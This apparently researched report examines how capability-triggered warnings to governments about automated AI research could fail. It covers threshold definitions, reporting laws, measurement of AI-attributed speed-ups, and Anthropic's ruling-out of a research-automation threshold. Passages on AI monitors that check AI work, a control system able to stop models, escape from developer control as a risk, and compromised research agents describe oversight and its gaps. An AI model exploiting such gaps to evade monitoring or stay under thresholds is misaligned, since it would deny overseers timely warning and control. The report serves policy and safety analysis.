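# How Early Warnings About Automated AI Research Can Fail

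## What is a capability-triggered warning, and what must go right for it to work?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development (R&D): writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, already hand much of this work to their own systems and want to hand over more. A capability-triggered warning would alert a government when that handover has reached a set point. The warning is due once a model crosses a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a defined response should begin, and before any harm has occurred.

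A capability-triggered warning works like a river gauge that sets off a flood warning when the water reaches a marked height. But a river's height is far easier to measure than a model's research ability, and the office that reads the gauge has no commercial stake in the reading.

### How much of the work AI systems now do

Nearly all the figures on automation come from the companies themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task here means completing most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt"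 while people supervise, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. On 30 November, the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models, gave newer OpenAI figures in a letter to the British prime minister. Inc. Russia reported that the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour working days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. None of this amounts to research without people, and *Recursive Self-Improvement and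 Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

### Why a government would want notice before harm

The main concern is a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better systems. If the loop is strong enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

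Whether the loop is strong enough depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. Chan and colleagues model progress as dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, where *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of effective research labour, λ describes how much extra labour helps, and β describes how fast new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, the software supplies the labour, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up when r = λ/β is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. They use central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. With the average values (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months.

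The doublings get faster over those 17 months, which matters for designing a warning. The first takes 4.5 months and the ninth about two weeks, so a three-month reporting lag would span less than one doubling at the start of the period and nearly four at the end.

The estimate is fragile, partly because it leaves out shortages of computing power and data. The 90% credible intervals for *r* extend below 1 in two of the three subfields. The historical data come from years in which computing power also grew fast, which probably pushes the estimates up. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level at which an explosion could start, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

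A government may want warning of an explosion even if it doesn't think one is likely. Legal safeguards and emergency plans can take years to set up, so officials who start only after the acceleration has begun will probably be late. Chan and colleagues give the example of engineered disease. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must make vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time. Chan and colleagues also fear that a state or company with a large lead could escape the checks that rivals, courts and legislatures now place on it.

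Partial automation also brings dangers that do not depend on *r*. Once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and an error those systems miss can carry over into the next generation of models. AISI's leaders made this point in their letter, according to Inc. Russia. Sarma and colleagues add that a company's research agent has insider-level access to its most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised the agent could subtly influence later systems.

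### Why governments cannot see it unaided

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often begins months before public release, and AISI's leaders warned that some of the most powerful models may never be released. A government that monitors only released models therefore finds out about new capabilities late or not at all.

In the autumn of 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research at the company's invitation. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. The acceleration came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is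 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that scores jumped once, at one model, and otherwise grew at the same pace as before. The internal models' scores rule out that explanation.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appeared in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also acknowledged that outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast research is moving, because most of it happens inside the frontier companies.

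### The six steps of a warning

A capability-triggered warning works only if six steps happen in order, and each can fail in its own way. Someone measures what the model can do, then compares the result with the threshold. Someone, usually the developer, then makes a declaration, the formal statement that the model has crossed the threshold. A government receives a notice. Officials believe and understand it, and then they act.

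| Step | How it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Measure the capability | The figures are partial, self-reported or confined to released models |
| 2. Compare it with a threshold | The threshold is too vague for anyone to say that a model has crossed it |
| 3. Declare | The developer times or splits its gains to stay below the threshold |
| 4. Notify | The notice leaks and spurs rivals, or fear of a leak holds it back |
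| 5. Be believed and understood | Earlier false alarms have used up trust, or officials cannot interpret the notice |
| 6. Act | Nobody has the authority, the plan or the time |

The warning works only if every step works, so it can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the full chain would work only 53% of the time. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because real failures are unlikely to be independent. For example, a vague threshold makes evasion easier and also makes the notice harder to understand.

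Problems start at the first step because different measures of the same company give very different results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautioned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's benchmark figure for the company as a whole was 1.9.

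These numbers need not conflict, because faster coding does little for overall progress if experiments or decisions are the bottleneck. But a threshold could fall anywhere between them, and whether the model had crossed it would then depend on which measure the drafters had picked. The quantity most directly relevant to an intelligence explosion is the AI-attributable speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress runs because of AI labour, excluding the effect of extra staff and computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The 1.9 figure is therefore a rough upper bound on the AI-attributable speed-up.

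Once a developer has its measurements, it can issue a rule-out, which is an argument that the model has not reached the threshold. It can also declare the threshold crossed, or make a precautionary declaration, which means treating the threshold as crossed because nobody can rule that out.

In November 2026, OpenAI declared in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that it had assessed two new models for their ability to improve AI systems, and that the larger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in company policy. The passage, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Astra as the first of OpenAI's externally deployed models to meet that threshold. OpenAI had been using the model internally before the card came out. A public declaration at release can therefore come after the use that a government would most want to hear about.

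A company will not necessarily declare that it has crossed a threshold when the evidence convinces an informed outsider. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said only that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood in the coming weeks.

The last step has some precedent. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

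### What is law, what is a promise and what is only a proposal

Among the laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has the most to do with research inside companies. It requires frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they govern internal use of their models (Latham & Watkins, *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*). Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use of its frontier models" (quoted from the act in Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

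This does require a company to tell a government about internal use, but the duty is triggered by the calendar and the existence of an assessment. The share of a company's research done by its models could rise from a tenth to nine tenths without requiring any extra notice, unless the company itself had tied that change to catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These reports come after an incident, whereas a capability-triggered warning should come before one. The European Union's AI Act does use a threshold, requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches a set amount of training computation. That amount is a proxy for general capability and does not show whether people or AI systems are doing the developer's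 research. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds reporting on their risks, and companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the act.

Chan and colleagues examined the Californian, New York and European rules and concluded that mandatory frameworks either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. They suggested that governments consider requiring companies to report indicators such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, how fast algorithms are improving, and how research spending is divided among people, experiments and running AI systems. In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues similarly wrote that no systematic reporting exists "from frontier labs to leading hardware vendors" on the share of research that is automated, the computing power used for AI-directed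 experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas generated by AI systems. The two papers together indicate that no law yet requires a warning when AI research reaches a stated degree of automation.

The thresholds that do cover AI research are promises made in company policies. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is one. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that crossing it led OpenAI to take several steps before widening Astra's internal use. The company evaluated Astra's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. These safeguards are different from notifying a government.

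Some developers have also promised to notify governments. Anthropic's October 2024 policy committed the company to notify a US government body when a model needed more than baseline protections. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said the company aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and AISI's leaders observed that outsiders often cannot verify whether a developer keeps to its own limits. Governments have so far responded mostly with voluntary measures. AISI plans to draft industry standards on topics including the transparency of automated research, and a June 2026 White House executive order asked for early access to models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

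Two proposals in the United States would go further. One, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing, which its sponsor hoped to get in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

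The other is a draft that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress. It is closer to a warning in the sense used here, because someone other than the developer has the duty to report. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically review each large developer and its models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

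Under Anthropic's draft bill, as summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. Other agencies could not suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

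Automated research is not on that list. An evaluator who found that a model could do all of a company's research would have nothing to report under the 72-hour rule unless the finding also pointed to an imminent danger of one of the three kinds. This kind of warning is valuable because it gives people months to act, and waiting until a danger is imminent could use up most of that time. The draft's other provisions, such as public reports on new models, might still reveal the information, but more slowly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both texts would override some state laws, so passing either could also displace parts of SB 53.

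### False alarms and missed warnings

A false alarm is a warning given when the condition it warns of is absent. A missed warning is the absence of a warning when the condition is present. Unless the quality of the evidence changes, a rule that produces fewer of one will generally produce more of the other.

Suppose a law required a warning once a developer's pace of progress had doubled. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under a rule that uses the best estimate, no warning would be due, and if the true figure were 2.4, a needed warning would be missed. A stricter rule could require a warning unless the developer can rule out a doubling. Anthropic would then have to warn, which would be a false alarm if the true figure were 1.6. The choice of rule only determines which error is more likely. Better measurement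 reduces both, because a narrower interval leaves fewer cases in doubt.

Where to put the line then depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *M* the harm from a missed warning and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Warning does less expected harm than not warning when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when *p* exceeds F/(F + M). If a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a warning is worth giving at any probability above 10%, and about nine in ten of the warnings given near 10% would be false.

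This calculation treats each warning as a separate event. But people who receive many warnings may develop warning fatigue, a decline in attention that can occur whether or not the warnings were false. Each warning then makes people somewhat less likely to heed the next. A false alarm also brings delay and scrutiny for the developer, while a missed warning would mostly harm the public. A developer that writes its own declarations therefore has a reason to wait for stronger evidence than a government would want it to.

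## Are the thresholds clear enough for anyone to say they have been crossed?

Officials can estimate the chance that a model has crossed a threshold only if they know what counts as crossing it. Two well-informed people can agree on the facts about a company's research and still disagree about whether its models have crossed a threshold, because they interpret the threshold differently.

### What each threshold requires

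Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains an unusually detailed threshold that can be met in two ways. One is for Anthropic's models to become capable of replacing every research scientist and research engineer the company employs, at a cost within a factor of five.

The other is an acceleration test with several conditions. Anthropic must observe, or expect to observe, AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration.

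Double the rate means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Because yearly gains multiply, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

An earlier version of this definition referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant capabilities. The gap between the staff's own productivity estimates and METR's figure for capabilities shows that the difference is large.

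Checking the substitution test directly would mean handing the whole research programme to the models, then comparing their results and costs with those of the staff. No company is likely to do that, so someone has to extrapolate from smaller tasks. Anthropic's automation index, which gives a partial view, rates work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured. But the index measures the work models do now, while the substitution test concerns what they could do without the staff.

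To apply the acceleration test, an observer needs the scores of unreleased models, records of staff and computing power, and an estimate of what would have happened without AI. METR had much of this, but only because Anthropic invited it in. The word "expect" makes the threshold harder still to check, because a company can meet it based on forecasts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models. METR had listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept out of METR's public assessment. Outsiders therefore cannot check the forecasts behind Anthropic's declaration.

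Anthropic also decides for itself whether the threshold has been met. Its policy treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that one of the two tests is satisfied, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to its risk reports. The policy requires outside review when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that Anthropic has already concluded are over the threshold. That rule could expose a mistaken conclusion that a model is over the threshold, but it would not catch a mistaken conclusion that no model is. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for a review at any time, which partly addresses this problem.

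OpenAI set different thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model would reach the "High" level for self-improvement if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level was full automation of AI research, shown either by an AI agent better than human research scientists or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Readers of an OpenAI declaration therefore need to check which version it refers to.

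Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one level for acceleration and another for automation. A model reached the acceleration level if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Researchers as well as companies have drafted thresholds. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed two in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. A developer reaches Threshold One when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. It reaches Threshold Two when AI agents can improve rapidly, for example within a year, enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill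 tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to make this improvement with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

| Threshold | What someone would have to observe | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models doing all the research staff's work at an acceptable cost | Anthropic, or outsiders to whom it gives its models and cost records |
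| Anthropic, acceleration | A doubled pace, with AI as a plausible major cause | Anthropic, or an evaluator who sees unreleased models |
| OpenAI "High", 2025 | How much each researcher gains compared with 2024 | OpenAI, through staff surveys or trials with and without the model |
| OpenAI "Critical", 2025 | A superhuman research agent, or model generations arriving five times as fast | OpenAI; the public sees only the models it releases |
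| Google DeepMind acceleration, 2025 | Progress substantially above historical rates because of AI | Google DeepMind, once it has chosen a measure and a baseline |
| Google DeepMind automation, 2025 | A model doing the work of any AI research team | Google DeepMind |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold One | The loss from removing AI agents, compared with the loss from halving the staff | The developer, by estimate, since nobody would run the full experiment |
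| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold Two | Agents improving to catastrophic capabilities with little help | Nobody, safely, before it happens |

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers tell their home governments about catastrophic risks by the time they reach Threshold Two. This ties disclosure to the harder threshold to verify, because the only way to prove directly that it had been crossed would be to let the agents try. However, Clymer and colleagues do not propose Threshold Two as a legal test, and they call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

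They also thought that growing automation was unlikely to surprise developers who tracked signs such as the amount of code written by AI and staff reports of how useful the agents were. Anthropic's experience counts against that. Zinner compared successive versions of the company's share prospectus and found that in November 2026 it told investors it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

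### Vague words, unmeasured numbers and competing definitions

Some thresholds are unclear because their wording is vague. "Fully automate", for example, leaves open whether a model qualifies if people still approve its budget or rescue one project in fifty. "Dramatic" has no definite meaning without a number. Anthropic has supplied one, but its test still relies on "plausible", "substantially" and "seems likely".

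*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of vagueness across the industry. It scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

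Companies could fix part of this by copying one another. One that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. But it would score only 39% in the category that covers risk tolerances and the thresholds derived from them, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while the methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development. If those methods are still being developed, companies can't make their thresholds clear through better drafting alone.

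These scores warrant some caution. The benchmark builds on earlier work led by one of the authors, and the scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their actions. The assessment also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

A precise number does not help much if nobody knows how to measure the quantity. Anthropic's former AI R&D-5 threshold was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which the company put at roughly a thousandfold increase in effective training compute within a year. Effective compute combines the computing power a developer uses with an estimate of the gains from better algorithms. Developers can record the computing power they use, but the estimate depends on which tasks and older models they choose for comparison.

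Anthropic had run into a similar problem with its first policy, which included a sixfold buffer in scaling as a safety margin between rounds of testing. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

The current threshold is also hard to measure, because developers cannot observe "aggregate capabilities" directly. METR used an index built from benchmark scores, and its conclusion covers "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Progress on open-ended work, such as deciding which research direction is worth a year's effort, could be slower. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding the latest internal ones raised it from about 1.7 in an earlier system card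 to about 1.9, thezvi notes, and that increase is twice the distance left to the threshold.

The choice of baseline can matter just as much. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy calls for a comparison with progress that owed little to AI. If AI was already making research 10% faster during METR's baseline period, the recent pace would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1 times the pace without AI, which is above the threshold. But a baseline drawn only from the fastest stretch of that period could lower the ratio again. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it was fairly confident factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, so it would have grounds to use the faster rate as its baseline.

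Even thresholds that are each clear can conflict. Suppose a developer progressed 2.5 times as fast as it would have without AI. That pace would meet the main condition of Anthropic's acceleration test but fall far short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's 2025 "Critical" level. At Google DeepMind, someone would have to decide whether 2.5 was "substantial". So a government that received a notice from Anthropic and none from OpenAI could not conclude that Anthropic was ahead.

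### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The same problem affects "recursive self-improvement", the phrase that politicians and journalists use most. The Indian Express defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without any human intervention. This definition describes an ability, and nobody has reported a case that meets it.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes recursive self-improvement as a process in which AI systems use their own improvements to build more capable versions. Such a process can be weak or strong, and people can still be part of it. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier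 model to improve future ones, to slow recursive self-improvement. The two statements are consistent only if the term covers a process that has already begun with people involved.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, defines recursive self-improvement by its effect, as AI helping so much with later systems that it sharply accelerates their development. This definition comes close to Anthropic's acceleration test, and a company could meet it while people still made every major decision.

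Older texts define the threshold in other ways. OpenAI's 2023 framework, as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, described a system that improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. The test there is whether the feedback sustains itself. In 2024, an international group of scientists called for a red line against AI systems that improve themselves or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line depends on human approval, so a very fast loop could stay within it if people kept approving the improvements. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody had settled what would count as meaningful approval.

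In late 2026, someone could correctly describe recursive self-improvement at Anthropic as absent, under way or close to a declared threshold, depending on the definition. A legal duty to report "recursive self-improvement" would therefore let a developer choose a definition it had not yet met. The law would need to test for autonomy if the concern is losing human control, or for speed if the concern is having too little time to prepare.

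### How much of a speed-up is due to AI?

A test of speed still has to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". An example with invented numbers shows why.

Let the speed of progress equal labour^a × compute^(1−a). The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, describes how much progress depends on research labour rather than computing power. If *a* is 0.8, doubling labour raises the speed by 74%, while doubling compute raises it by 15%.

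Now suppose that a developer's progress triples while its human staff grows 1.3 times and its computing power doubles. Without any contribution from AI, the extra people and machines would have raised the speed by a factor of 1.3^a × 2^(1−a). Dividing the actual speed-up by that factor leaves the part due to AI:

AI-attributable speed-up = 3 / (1.3^a × 2^(1−a))

| Value of *a* | Speed-up from staff and compute | AI-attributable speed-up | Above a 2x threshold? |
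|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.86 | No |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 2.12 | Yes |

Whether the threshold has been crossed depends on whether the exponent *a* is above or below about 0.67. Below that value, the doubling of computing power accounts for enough of the tripling that AI's part is under two. Above it, computing power accounts for less of the gain and AI for more. Nobody has measured the exponent well enough to say whether it is above or below 0.67 at a real company, so a developer and a regulator could agree on every figure in the accounts and still reach opposite conclusions.

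The formula also oversimplifies the task by treating the effects of staff, computing power and AI as factors that multiply together and can be divided out one at a time. In a real company, a larger computing budget may be useful mainly because AI agents can run the extra experiments. The gain then comes from both together, and the share credited to AI depends on the accounting method.

Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear which baseline to use. If the rate it would "expect" without AI means the old trend, the developer in the example has tripled its pace and clearly passed double. It would then only have to ask whether AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the gain. But the expected rate could also mean what the developer's present staff and computers would achieve without AI. With *a* at 0.5, that rate is 1.61 times the old one, so the developer's actual pace is 1.86 times the expected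 rate, which is below double. One reason to prefer the looser reading is that the stricter one would make the separate condition about AI's role almost redundant.

In Anthropic's case the exponent may matter less, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. If the total speed-up is 1.9, AI's part is about 1.7, whether the 80% is applied to the extra 0.9 or on a logarithmic scale. But the total could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

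Threshold One from Clymer and colleagues does not depend on the exponent *a*, at least in this simple model. Suppose AI agents multiply what each person gets done by a factor *m*. Removing the agents then divides effective labour by *m*, while laying off half the staff divides it by two. The same exponent applies to both losses, so the developer is over the threshold whenever *m* is above two. The developer still has to measure *m*, but that is a narrower job, and it can do this by running trials in which some teams work without agents for a few weeks.

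A developer could also cross Threshold One long before reaching the acceleration that Anthropic's policy describes. In the title of a note, METR describes the uplift to Anthropic's researchers as "plausibly >2x", and the staff's own estimates are far higher. With *m* at two and *a* at 0.5, overall progress would be only 1.41 times as fast.

### When vagueness is useful

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that asking for a strong argument instead leaves room to adapt. Precise tests in this field soon stop being useful, because models reach the top score and developers can learn to work around them. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks named in its year-old policy because it thought newer ones gave a stronger assessment.

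The declaration of 10 November is good evidence for this defence. METR's best estimate was still just short of a doubling, but Anthropic could make the declaration because its policy allows it to act on expectations. Anthropic explained that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over. Room for judgement can therefore matter more than precision when a warning is meant to arrive early.

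A threshold that depends on judgement only works if whoever makes the judgement is willing to give the warning. It can suit a company deciding when to tighten its own security, or researchers and officials who need a common vocabulary, but it suits a legal duty much less well. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a policy treats a threshold as met only when the company determines that it is, a company that never makes the determination has arguably broken no promise. A regulator would have to show that the company acted in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that a number exceeded a limit.

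Enforcement is even harder when people honestly disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although the company's public report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. Anthropic was less definite in the private version, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). A regulator could hardly prove either position wrong with a threshold worded like this.

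Anthropic concedes that organisations may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and says that third parties should probably decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. An outside judge could apply the thresholds flexibly without having the developer's incentive to wait, provided that it saw the unredacted evidence. Anthropic also suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder responses. Notifying a government is milder than halting a project, so a duty to notify could rest on an earlier and cruder measure than Anthropic's test, such as the result of a trial in which teams work without their agents.

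## What happened when models came close to a threshold?

Anthropic had to apply one of these thresholds in February 2026, while preparing to release its model Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy then included AI R&D-4, a threshold that a model would reach once it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, explains in unusual detail how the company decided that Opus 4.6 was still below this threshold.

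### How Anthropic ruled out AI R&D-4

Anthropic had hoped to use tests to determine whether a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. It had built a set of AI research tasks and chosen a pass mark for each, usually equivalent to several hours of an expert's work. If a model fell short of the pass marks, Anthropic could rule out AI R&D-4 without much argument.

Opus 4.6 beat most of them, some by a wide margin. One task was to speed up the training of a small language model. The expert solution that served as the pass mark made training four times as fast, and Opus 4.6 made it 34 times as fast. Another task was to optimise a kernel, a small piece of code that does much of the heavy arithmetic in AI systems. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the kernel 300 times as fast. Opus 4.6's best attempt made it 427 times as fast.

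Opus 4.6 failed the hard version of a forecasting task, and its compiler for an unfamiliar programming language passed 66% of the complex tests, below the pass mark of 90%. The model also narrowly failed a set of 45 software problems that Anthropic used to check for a lower level of autonomy, solving 21.2 on average when it needed 22.5. Anthropic still concluded that most of the research tasks were saturated, meaning the model scored too high for the results to help rule anything out.

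The kernel score depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. An experimental scaffold produced the 427-fold result, while the best result with Anthropic's standard scaffold was 190-fold. Anthropic took the gap as a sign that its tools were limiting performance more than the model was. A developer can therefore get closer to a threshold by improving its tools, without training or releasing a new model, and a rule that required testing only at release would miss that progress.

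Because the tests were saturated, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their area, given three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic said that all five either became more pessimistic on reflection or had been thinking of an easier or different threshold. It reported the final result as 0 of 16.

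The staff gave substantive reasons for doubt. They reported that the model had trouble managing a week of ambiguous work by itself, weighing the organisation's priorities, and revising its plans when it learned something new. Their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count against ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold. It wrote only that it expected a model over the threshold to receive many of them, from most or all parts of the company. Anthropic did have a rule for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, which it would treat as below the threshold if most of the staff surveyed thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

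Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a model could satisfy this rule even if a quarter of the staff believed it could do the job, though their belief would be strong evidence of a real chance that it could. He agreed that Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold, but said he would have been much less sure from the system card alone. In the survey on Opus 4.6, five of the 16 staff (31%) at first gave the kind of answer Greenblatt described. Even on those uncorrected answers, Opus 4.6 would have passed the first half of the old rule.

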